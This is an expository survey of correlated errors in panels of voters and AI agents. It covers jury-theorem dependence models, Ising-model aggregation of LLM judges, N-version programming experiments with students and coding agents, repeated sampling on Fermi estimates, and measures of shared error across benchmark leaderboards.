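Jury theorists studied dependent votes long before language models existed. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced two models of dependence for juries and for machines that work as long as most of their components do. *Bridging Dependence* credits them with an early version of the opinion-leader model. In this model, a leader who does not vote forms an opinion, and each agent adopts it with probability π, independently of the others, and otherwise relies on its own judgment. The leader can represent any shared influence, such as the quality of the evidence in court.

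If the leader is exactly as accurate as the agents, the error correlation between any two agents is π². Two agents' errors are linked only when both follow the leader, which happens with probability π². In that case, they always vote alike. A correlation of 0.39 therefore corresponds to agents that follow the leader about 62% of the time.

In this model, a majority vote improves on a single agent in large groups only when the correlation is below a threshold. Suppose the leader and each agent's own judgment are right 70% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a large group can still be right only if more than half the agents ignore the leader and judge correctly. So (1 − π) × 0.7 must exceed 0.5, which requires π to be below 0.286, or the correlation to be below about 0.08. Below that threshold, majority accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Above it, the majority of a large group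 is right only when the leader is, which is 70% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* gives a general form of the threshold that also covers votes among more than two options.

Panels with the same average accuracy and correlation can differ in how often their majority is right, depending on the source of the correlation. The panel with accuracies of 95% and 55% has an average accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.21. An opinion-leader model with the same average accuracy and correlation has π = 0.46. In that model, about 87% of agents are right when the leader is right and about 40% when the leader is wrong, so the majority vote of a very large panel is right 75% of the time. If the correlation comes from moderately hard items instead, the majority vote is practically always right.

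Following a leader can also help if the leader is more accurate than the agents. Suppose the leader is right 95% of the time, the agents' own judgments are right 70% of the time, and each agent follows the leader half the time. Each agent's accuracy rises to 82.5%, and a majority vote among many agents is right about 95% of the time. The error correlation is only 0.08, compared with 0.25 when agents just as often follow a leader who is right 70% of the time. A low correlation is therefore not evidence that agents rarely rely on the same influence. *Bridging Dependence* also shows that when agents differ in accuracy, every pair still has the same covariance, but the correlation varies from pair to pair.

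In 1992, Krishna Ladha took a more general approach and set an upper limit on the average correlation between votes, whatever its source. According to Kaniovski's *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008), both conclusions of Condorcet's theorem still hold if the average correlation is below this limit, which is lower for larger juries. Ladha's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a panel that fails it may still vote accurately. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that Ladha also showed that negative dependence between groups of voters can make majorities more accurate, even when some voters are poorly informed.

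### Choosing a partner for an agent

Designers who want agents to check or back up one another often look for pairs with a low error correlation. Whether this works depends on the probability that both agents are wrong, which follows from the definition of correlation. The product of the two error indicators is 1 if both agents are wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average is P(both wrong). The covariance of the indicators is this average minus p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates. The correlation φ is the covariance divided by σ₁σ₂, the product of the indicators' standard deviations. Rearranging gives the formula from the first section, P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φσ₁σ₂. Kaniovski uses the same identity for two correct votes, with the same φ, because swapping right and wrong for both agents leaves the correlation unchanged.

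Suppose an agent with a 10% error rate needs a backup, and the pair fails only if both are wrong:

| Backup's error rate | Error correlation (φ) | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 6.9% |
| 40% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 60% | 0 | 6.0% |

The backup with a 40% error rate is less correlated with the first agent than the backup with a 10% error rate, but it fails together with the first agent more often. Its correlation would have to fall to about 0.10 to match the stronger backup. A backup that errs more than 55% of the time would be a worse choice than the stronger backup even if its errors were independent of the first agent's.

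Selecting partners by low φ also tends to favour weak agents, because unequal error rates limit how high φ can go. If one agent is wrong on 10% of items and a second is wrong on those items and another 30%, the second is worthless as a backup to the first. Their φ is still only 0.41, less than the 0.5 of the stronger backup in the table. The joint error rate is a better guide, and a designer with enough labelled items to estimate φ can measure that rate directly.

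### What pairwise correlations leave open

With three agents, even exact knowledge of every error rate and every pairwise correlation does not settle how often the majority is right. The majority is wrong if at least two agents are, so

P(majority wrong) = P(1 and 2 wrong) + P(1 and 3 wrong) + P(2 and 3 wrong) − 2 × P(all wrong)

The subtraction is necessary because each of the first three terms includes the cases in which all the agents are wrong, so their sum counts those cases three times. Error rates and pairwise correlations determine the first three terms but not the last one.

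Take three agents that are each wrong half the time, with errors that are independent in every pair. Each pair is then wrong together on a quarter of the items, and the three pairwise terms add up to 3/4. The following cases all fit this description:

| Number of agents wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always even (0 or 2) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Fully independent | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Always odd (1 or 3) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

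In the even case, either no agent is wrong or exactly two are, and these four patterns are equally common. Knowing whether one agent is wrong doesn't help predict whether any other single agent is wrong, but knowing this about two agents determines whether the third is wrong. The same holds in the odd case. All three pairwise error correlations are exactly 0 in both cases, although the majority is three times as likely to be wrong in the even case as in the odd one. The odd case has the highest rate of all three agents being wrong together, but it also has the most accurate majority because it never has exactly two agents in error.

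Real agents are unlikely to follow such a strict pattern, but majority accuracy remains uncertain with more ordinary numbers. Kaniovski calculates that if three voters are each right 75% of the time and have pairwise correlations of 0.2, their majority accuracy can be anywhere from 70%, worse than a single voter, to 90%, better than the 84.4% of independent voters. This range follows from the formula above. Each pair is wrong together on 10% of items, so all three voters may be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 10% of items, and each additional percentage point raises majority accuracy by two points.

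To predict a single value for majority accuracy, an analyst has to assume something about the higher-order correlations, which involve three or more agents. Kaniovski compares several assumptions. If all the higher-order correlations are zero, majority accuracy in this example falls to 78.8%. If the analyst uses the distribution closest to independence, measured by squared differences, it stays at 84.4%. Kaniovski proves that when voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, majority accuracy under this second assumption does not depend on the level of correlation, as long as the resulting probabilities are valid.

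Pairwise correlations leave more of the dependence unspecified in larger panels. Nine agents have 36 pairwise correlations and 466 higher-order ones. The higher-order correlations may not all be able to equal zero. Kaniovski notes that for n equally accurate and equally correlated voters, this requires a pairwise correlation of at most 2/(n − 1), or 0.25 for nine. Nine such agents with a pairwise correlation of 0.39 must therefore have some nonzero higher-order correlations.

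### Votes that interact

If independence gives the wrong weights, a designer can model the dependence and derive a better rule. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose atoms tend to align with one another. In place of atoms there are judges, whose votes J₁ to Jₖ are 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a given true answer Y, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

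exp( Σ hᵢJᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ )

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. A larger hᵢ makes judge i more likely to vote yes. A positive coupling wᵢⱼ makes it more likely that judges i and j both vote yes, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the couplings are zero, the votes are independent given the true answer. Both h and w can differ between yes items and no items.

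Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that the answer is yes:

log-odds = constant + Σ ΔhᵢJᵢ + Σ ΔwᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ

Here Δ is the value on yes items minus the value on no items. If the couplings are the same for both kinds of item, every Δwᵢⱼ is zero and the pair terms cancel. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, as under independence, but with different weights and a different threshold. If the couplings depend on the true answer, the best rule is quadratic, so a pair of yes votes carries its own weight in addition to the weights of the two votes.

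An example with two judges shows why a weighted vote can fail. Suppose each judge votes yes half the time, whatever the true answer, but the two always agree when the true answer is no and always disagree when it is yes. Neither vote is informative alone, and no weighting of the two can separate yes items from no items, but checking whether the judges agree always gives the correct answer.

Assuming independence can give the wrong answer even where a weighted vote would be the best rule. In an example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike and judge 2 tends to vote against them, regardless of the true answer. On one item, judge 1 votes no while judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A calculation that uses each judge's correct voting rates on yes and no items but assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes, when the correct probability is 4%. The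 error comes from multiplying the separate probabilities that judges 2 and 3 vote yes, which implies that both do so on about 10% of yes items. They actually do so on about 0.03%.

The example proves that the label can flip, but not that this is common. Judges 1 and 3 vote incorrectly more than half the time, and the pattern in the example appears on only about one item in 400. Across all eight possible patterns, the published probabilities imply that the independence-based rule is wrong on 16.2% of items and the best rule on 13.8%.

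### Errors that more judges do not remove

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that such losses can persist even in a large panel. Their first theorem extends the two-judge case to any number of judges. Each judge again votes yes half the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. On yes items, the judges are coupled strongly enough that a large majority votes the same way, whether yes or no. On no items, they split about evenly. The votes don't affect the answer of a rule that assumes independence, so it always picks the more common answer. If yes and no are equally common, this rule is wrong half the time with any number of judges. A rule that uses the size of the majority but not its direction becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

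Judges who are individually no better than a coin toss are an extreme case, so a second theorem covers judges who are better than chance. For example, suppose that about 30% of a large panel votes "yes" when the correct answer is "no". When the correct answer is "yes", 93% of the panel votes "yes" on four items out of five, but only 7% does on the fifth. A single judge then votes "yes" on 76% of the items where "yes" is correct and 30% of the items where "no" is correct. A rule that assumes conditional independence counts a 7% share of "yes" votes as strong evidence for "no". If the two answers are equally common, this rule is wrong on 10% of all items, however many judges vote. The best rule makes almost no errors because it counts a share near 30% as a "no" and a share near 7% or 93% as a "yes".

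A designer using that rule would have to read a nearly unanimous no as a sign that the answer is yes, which would be reckless without solid evidence about how the panel behaves on each kind of item. The theorems show that the loss can persist under some conditions, but not how often real panels meet those conditions.

A third theorem concerns a hidden factor, such as an item's difficulty, that affects all the judges on that item. The excess error can persist here too, but only if the independence-based rule and the best rule still give different answers for some shares of yes votes in a very large panel. If the judges are equally accurate on yes and no items and both answers are equally common, the two rules coincide in the theorem's setting, so assuming independence does not reduce accuracy.

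Treating the votes as independent still produces far too much confidence. The theorem's formulas include a case in which each judge is right about 60% of the time and, in a large panel, the correct probability of yes equals the share of yes votes. If 70 of 100 judges vote yes, the probability of yes is about 70%, but multiplying the votes as if they were independent gives odds of more than ten million to one. A designer who needs only a yes or no might accept this overconfidence, but not one who uses the probability to decide when to call in a person.

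The Ising model can also miss dependence, because it contains only pairwise couplings. If it were fitted to the three agents whose number of errors is always even, its couplings would all be zero and the agents would appear independent. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that a strong hidden factor can create interactions among three or more judges, which a model would need further terms to represent.

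### A test on three tasks

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the rules on three tasks. Judges had to decide whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a summary of a news article was correct. The rules had to be learned from the votes alone, without the correct labels, by a procedure like Dawid and Skene's. The accuracies that Balasubramanian and colleagues reported at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 were:

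| Task | Independence | Same couplings for yes and no | Separate couplings for yes and no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summarization | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing couplings at all. On relevance, couplings shared by yes and no items add 7.9 percentage points, and separate couplings add another 1.3. The model with shared couplings still produces a weighted vote, so the larger gain comes entirely from better weights and a better threshold. For these tasks, a designer could get most of the benefit from a weighted vote by estimating its weights without assuming independence.

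On summarization, the fuller model did worse than the simpler one by five items in a thousand. This may be chance, or the fuller model may have had too little data. With ten judges, it has 90 couplings to estimate instead of 45, and the summarization dataset was the smallest of the three, with 1,100 items in the first version of the study. In that version, which used only six judges and so had far fewer couplings to estimate, the fuller model did better on summarization, by 68% to 64%.

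It is more certain that the Ising models improve on independence than by how much. In the first version, Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the models' settings by hand for best performance, which probably helped the Ising models more because the independence-based rule has fewer settings to tune.

The fitted couplings also give some evidence of which judges depend on each other. On toxicity, the average coupling was between 0.44 and 0.57 for judges from the same developer and 0.30 for judges from different ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that couplings are consistently stronger within a developer's models, but on summarization the DeepSeek judges had an average coupling of 0.098, slightly below the 0.111 between developers. The couplings between developers were positive on all three tasks, but the models did not necessarily learn the same mistakes. The Ising model has no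 separate term for item difficulty, so items that are hard for every judge also raise the couplings.

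## Controlled experiments: separately written programs and repeated samples

Software engineers tested the independence assumption decades before anyone combined language models. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. The programs correspond to agents and the inputs to items. The case for the method relied on multiplying failure probabilities, which assumes that the programs fail independently.

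### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes and used 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, drawn separately for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

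The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that no program fails on an input and the probability that exactly one does, assuming independence. They subtracted both from one to get the probability that at least two fail together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), this amounts to about 127 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. Three or more independent programs with these failure rates would fail together on fewer than one input in the million, but this happened on 704.

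In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so the students' shared surroundings do not explain the result. Programs with the same mistake also did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results only in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of the four fail. Other programmers overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

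Voting still greatly reduced failures. The published counts imply that a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson had not followed a proper N-version process. They said the problem was too small, the programming too casual and the testing inadequate. They contrasted Knight and Leveson's experiment with one at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which produced six versions of a flight control program in six programming languages. The UCLA researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

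In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs. This had happened in their own experiment, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA researchers had not published failure rates, so nobody could compare the two experiments on this point. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification left programmers little room to differ because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results.

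A further experiment offers better evidence than either side's account of its own methods. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, studied 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the group included one of their critics, John Kelly, and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson concluded that independence had failed for one problem, and that reliability estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues more generally that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in systems that must be extremely reliable. In commercial aviation, critical systems are allowed to fail no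 more than about once in a billion hours, and no practical test would run long enough to show whether joint failures are that rare.

### Inputs of varying difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all potential programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen at random and work separately, the probability that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

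P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

Independence predicts the squared average, and the variance is the excess over that prediction. The excess is zero only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input. This is the same effect as in the easy-and-hard example. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper, describes this idea as variation in the "difficulty" of inputs.

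Even when programs rarely fail, assuming independence can overstate the reliability of a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they made up a distribution they thought plausible. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. If programs were independent, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Under their model, it takes 17 programs to reach the same reliability.

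The formula describes the average over many possible pairs of programs. The two programs in a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, so a designer who has tested a set of programs can sometimes choose a better combination than a random choice would give. The model also does not explain why some inputs are hard, because an ambiguous specification and a common gap in programmers' knowledge of geometry would raise θ in the same way.

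### Programs written by language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by coding agents, which are language models with software for writing and running code. They used the original specification and tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million further inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

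This excess is smaller than in 1986, at 3.7 times the expected number instead of almost ten times, but voting helped less. A majority vote of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program, so voting removed about two-thirds of failures. With the students' programs, voting would have removed about 95%.

The test statistic does not show this difference because it counts the inputs on which two or more programs fail, but not how many programs fail on each input. The published results imply that 16 of the 48 programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Any three-program vote that included two of these programs would therefore fail on all 419. The 16 programs included some in each of the three programming languages and came from more than one agent system, so varying the language and agent system did not prevent the overlap.

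Most of the joint failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle contains them if they form an obtuse triangle. Ron and colleagues trace most errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is plausible for some conditions on angles, where they found an ambiguity, but the circle error looks more like a mistake in geometry, which a clearer specification might not have prevented.

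A single specification can't show how common such overlaps are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming problems, using twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of a problem's T tests, and their failures are independent, they should fail together on F₁F₂/T tests on average. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than this. On inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted values, the share was 71.8%.

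The comparison is within each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the result. Differences in difficulty between the tests for a single problem can still explain it, because the formula assumes those tests are equally hard. Separating ordinary from extreme inputs reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any test failures from 88% to 91%. This is 44% of the gain that Nogueira and colleagues calculated for independent programs, and the figure falls to 24% when all five programs come from the same model. Prompt style made little difference. Same-model groups were nevertheless more reliable than mixed groups, at 94% compared with 91%, probably because stronger models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests, so the experiment did not vary diversity and accuracy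 separately.

### Splitting the error of a language model's answer

A finished program gives one result on each input, so experiments with separately written programs cannot show how much the result would vary if the same author started again. With a language model, however, researchers can ask the same question hundreds of times. In their estimation study, Fortuna and Bertalanič collected about 350 answers per question from most of their 15 models before the agents saw each other's answers. The main set was 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank.

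On their order-of-magnitude scale, an estimate that is 100 times too high has an error of +2. Fortuna and Bertalanič divided the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error shared by its answers to one question, and u is the residual error of each answer. Suppose a model's estimates are on average 0.5 orders of magnitude too high across all questions, but 2 orders too high on one question. Then μ is 0.5, and c is 1.5 for that question. An answer to that question that is 1.8 orders too high has a residual of −0.2.

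Averaging can reduce only the residual. If A is the variance of c across questions and B is the average variance of u within a question, the mean of N independent answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

In the median model, A accounted for 90.6% of A + B, so even an unlimited number of answers would remove less than a tenth of the error variance. Measured by the effective number of votes, thirty answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. The same limit applies to the median and to any other rule whose result shifts by c when every answer shifts by c.

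### Two simulated teams

To find out why averaging helped so little, Fortuna and Bertalanič compared real teams of up to thirty agents with two kinds of simulated team.

In the first simulation, each member's answer was a random draw from the model's recorded answers to the same question. These simulated agents are independent given the question but keep the error that the model's answers have in common. If real teammates had depended on each other further, real teams would have done worse than the simulated ones. For teams of thirty, the median difference was only 0.005 orders of magnitude, which agrees with the near-zero correlations between teammates' residuals.

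The second simulation used the same answers but gave each error a random sign, so an estimate 100 times too high had an even chance of being counted as 100 times too low. This kept the size of the errors but removed their common direction, so the agents were unbiased on each question as well as independent.

The results for four models show how far apart the simulations are. The figures are average absolute errors in orders of magnitude, with individual errors capped at 5:

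| Model | One agent | Real team of 30 | Simulated: independent | Simulated: independent and unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.41 |
| qwen2.5-72b | 1.86 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 0.41 |
| marin-8b | 2.50 | 2.37 | 2.38 | 0.57 |
| mistral-7b | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.78 | 0.76 |

Across the 15 models, real teams of thirty agents reduced error relative to a single agent by a median of 1.7% and by at most 5.4%. Independent and unbiased agents would have reduced it by 74–79%. The gap between a real team and its independent counterpart was largest for mistral-7b, whose runs mixed two versions of the prompt.

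The usual argument for averaging assumes that answers are independent and centred on the truth. On these questions, the answers were independent given the item but not centred on the truth. A designer who tested only for dependence between teammates would have found almost none and might have expected a large gain from adding agents.

The random signs set an optimistic standard, because no model's answers jump between 100 times too high and 100 times too low. But the conclusion does not depend on this choice. Fortuna and Bertalanič also simulated teams whose members' errors came from different questions, again with random signs. These teams reduced the error by 51–63%.

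All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their estimates towards about a million. This trend accounts for some of the error that a model's answers share, but it explained a median of only 17% of A. After removing it, Fortuna and Bertalanič still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors on the same questions. Something else about the questions, or about what the models had learned, pushed their errors in the same direction.

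### What debate, mixing and prompts changed

If the shared error limits averaging, an intervention has to change that error, not just the spread of the answers. Debate mostly changed the spread. Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read their teammates' answers and revise their own in two further rounds. In teams of five, the typical spread fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents gave the same final number on at least half the questions. Yet the median change in A was only −0.9%. Averaging and debate together reduced error by 2.1% relative to a single agent, but required fifteen answers instead of one.

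Even the small improvement from debate may not have come from agents reading each other's answers. In a second set of runs, agents could revise their answers after seeing only their own previous reply. Their teams' error fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 for agents that saw their teammates' answers, although the difference was not significant. The spread of answers grew when agents saw only their own reply and shrank when they saw their teammates' answers. Reading those answers therefore produced the agreement, but revision alone was enough to produce the gain, so agreement reached through debate was not evidence that a team had moved closer to the truth.

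A software fault complicates these results because it showed some agents a misread version of a teammate's answer. Excluding the affected teams left the main findings for single-model teams unchanged. The fault affected nearly a third of mixed-model teams, and Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debate in teams of this kind.

Mixing models worked better than adding samples of one model. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average of the five single-model teams, but it was not significantly better than the best of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič also scored 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none significantly outperformed a team of only the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. One mixture did when they combined answers using the median instead of the geometric mean. Among five-model mixtures, the members' average accuracy almost completely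 determined the team's error, while the average correlation between their errors hardly predicted it. In this pool, choosing the most accurate model would have worked better than looking for a diverse team.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0, which makes a model's answers more random, more than quadrupled their spread but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Averaging cancelled more error at the higher temperature, but only enough to offset the added noise.

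Changing how the agents approached the questions had larger effects, though not always good ones. When each agent received a different template for breaking down the problem, team error fell by 4.6%, but the result was not significant after correcting for the six prompt changes tested. Asking agents to list factors for a calculator to multiply increased the error by about half an order of magnitude. Arithmetic was evidently not the main problem, and multiplying several badly chosen factors can produce a worse estimate than a direct guess.

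Using known answers to other questions to correct the estimates helped slightly. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a linear correction on nine-tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. With the correction, averaging thirty answers gave an error 4.3% lower than a single agent's, compared with 1.5% lower without it. The improvement came from removing the overall bias μ. A barely changed, because the correction used only the estimate, which doesn't show which questions the model misunderstood.

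### How far the estimation results extend

The models in the study had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and 11 of the 15 had fewer than 15 billion. They ran with extended reasoning switched off and limited reply length. The results therefore do not show how much repeated sampling would help with the strongest current models, or with models that can look up the quantities they need.

The task also matters. Fermi estimates can all be wrong in the same direction by any amount, whereas a vote on a multiple-choice question depends only on which option is most common. The finding held on 500 questions from Science Olympiad competitions, where teams of thirty reduced error by a median of 1.0%. But on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, teams of one model, gpt-oss-20b, reduced error by 21.7%. The shared component was unusually small for that model on those questions, at 19%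 of its error variance, so the formula predicts a larger gain.

Errors in the answer key could make the models appear to share errors, since models that answered correctly would all miss the recorded value in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed with each other but were far from the key, and found 29. Four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 questions lowered the typical error only slightly. This check could miss errors in the key on questions where the models disagreed with each other.

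## Surveys of benchmark answers: how far different models share errors

Repeated samples from one model share most of their error, so designers often combine different models instead. Public leaderboards make it easy to check whether different models fail on different questions. They test dozens or hundreds of models on the same questions, and some publish every answer as well as the final scores.

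### A table of models and items

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per question, and each cell holds the option the model chose. Comparing the cells with the answer key gives a second table of error indicators. An analyst can then compare any two rows. A leaderboard with 349 models has 60,726 such pairs.

Surveys of benchmark answers usually include one answer per model to each question. They can show that two models tend to fail on the same questions, but not whether the models' answers to a particular question would vary independently across repeated runs. The correlations in these surveys therefore describe errors across a whole test, and they arise partly because some questions are harder than others.

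### Measures of shared error

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 70 questions, each is right alone on another 10, and both are wrong on the remaining 10. On six of those last ten, they choose the same wrong option. The common measures of similarity give very different numbers for this pair:

| Measure | This pair | Independent models with the same accuracy |
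|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76% | 65% |
| Error correlation (φ) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Error consistency | 0.375 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Agreement when at least one is wrong | 20% | 4% |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0 |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, right or wrong. It rises with accuracy because the models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models are both right on 81% of questions if each has 90% accuracy, but on only 25% if each has 50% accuracy.

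The error correlation adjusts for accuracy but uses only the error indicators. It would still be 0.375 if the models had chosen different wrong options on all ten of their shared failures. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, has the same limitation. If c is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, then

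error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e), where e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here e is the value of c that independent models would produce. In the example, c is 0.80 and e is 0.68. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals φ.

Agreement when both models are wrong takes into account which wrong option each model chose. If the models picked at random among the wrong options of a question with k options, they would agree at a rate of 1/(k − 1). But this measure does not depend on how often the models fail together. If the two models in the example were both wrong on only five questions and chose the same option on three of them, the measure would still be 60%, although φ would be 0.06. On yes-or-no questions, the measure is always 100% because there is only one wrong option.

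Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy and also distinguishes between wrong options. It uses the probability that a model assigns to each option, instead of only its top choice:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

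CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The sum runs over the options o of a question, p₁(o) is the probability the first model gives option o, and p̄₁ is the average probability it gives the correct option. The observed term is how often the models would agree if each sampled its answers from its own probabilities. An analyst who knows only the chosen options can give each of them a probability of 1. The result in the example is 0.31, and it would be 0.13 if the models never chose the same wrong option.

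Goel and colleagues show how the probabilities matter with an example of two models and two questions, each with options A and B. The first model gives A probabilities of 90% and 80%, and the second gives it 70% and 60%. A is correct on the first question and B on the second. Both models choose A on both questions, so their error consistency is 1. The observed term is 0.61 and the expected term is 0.505, so CAPA is only 0.21.

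The lower value reflects the models' uncertainty, but it can mislead a designer who uses only their top answers. Suppose two identical models give the correct answer a probability of 60% on every yes-or-no question. The observed and expected terms are then both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. This is correct for random samples from the two models, which would be independent, but their top answers would always match.

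None of these measures adjusts for item difficulty. In the easy-and-hard example, φ and CAPA are both 0.27, although the agents are independent given the item.

CAPA also assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that two models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as this assumption implies. A single tempting wrong option can therefore make CAPA positive for two otherwise unrelated models. Tieman and Markou's own measure starts from how often two models agree when at least one is wrong, and uses other models' wrong answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. It ranks pairs of models in almost the same order as CAPA, so the assumption matters less for finding the most similar pairs than for deciding whether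 a pair is more similar than chance.

Their starting measure is also the product of two others. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and the second is how often they choose the same option when both are wrong. In the example, both models are wrong on 10 of the 30 questions that at least one gets wrong, and they choose the same option on 6 of those 10, so the starting measure is 1/3 × 60%, or 20%.

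### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, uses answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, covers 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard covers 71 open and proprietary models and 14,042 questions with four options.

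When two models were both wrong on Hugging Face, they chose the same option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Helm, the rates were 60% and 33.3%. Agreement exceeded the chance level for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

These baselines treat all wrong options as equally attractive. Test writers usually try to make wrong options plausible, but some end up more plausible than others. Agreement above chance therefore shows that models' wrong answers converge, which makes voting less reliable, but it does not show that the models learned the same mistakes from the same data.

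To find out which pairs agree most, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression across all pairs. The coefficients imply the following levels and differences in agreement when both models are wrong:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair with no shared features | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

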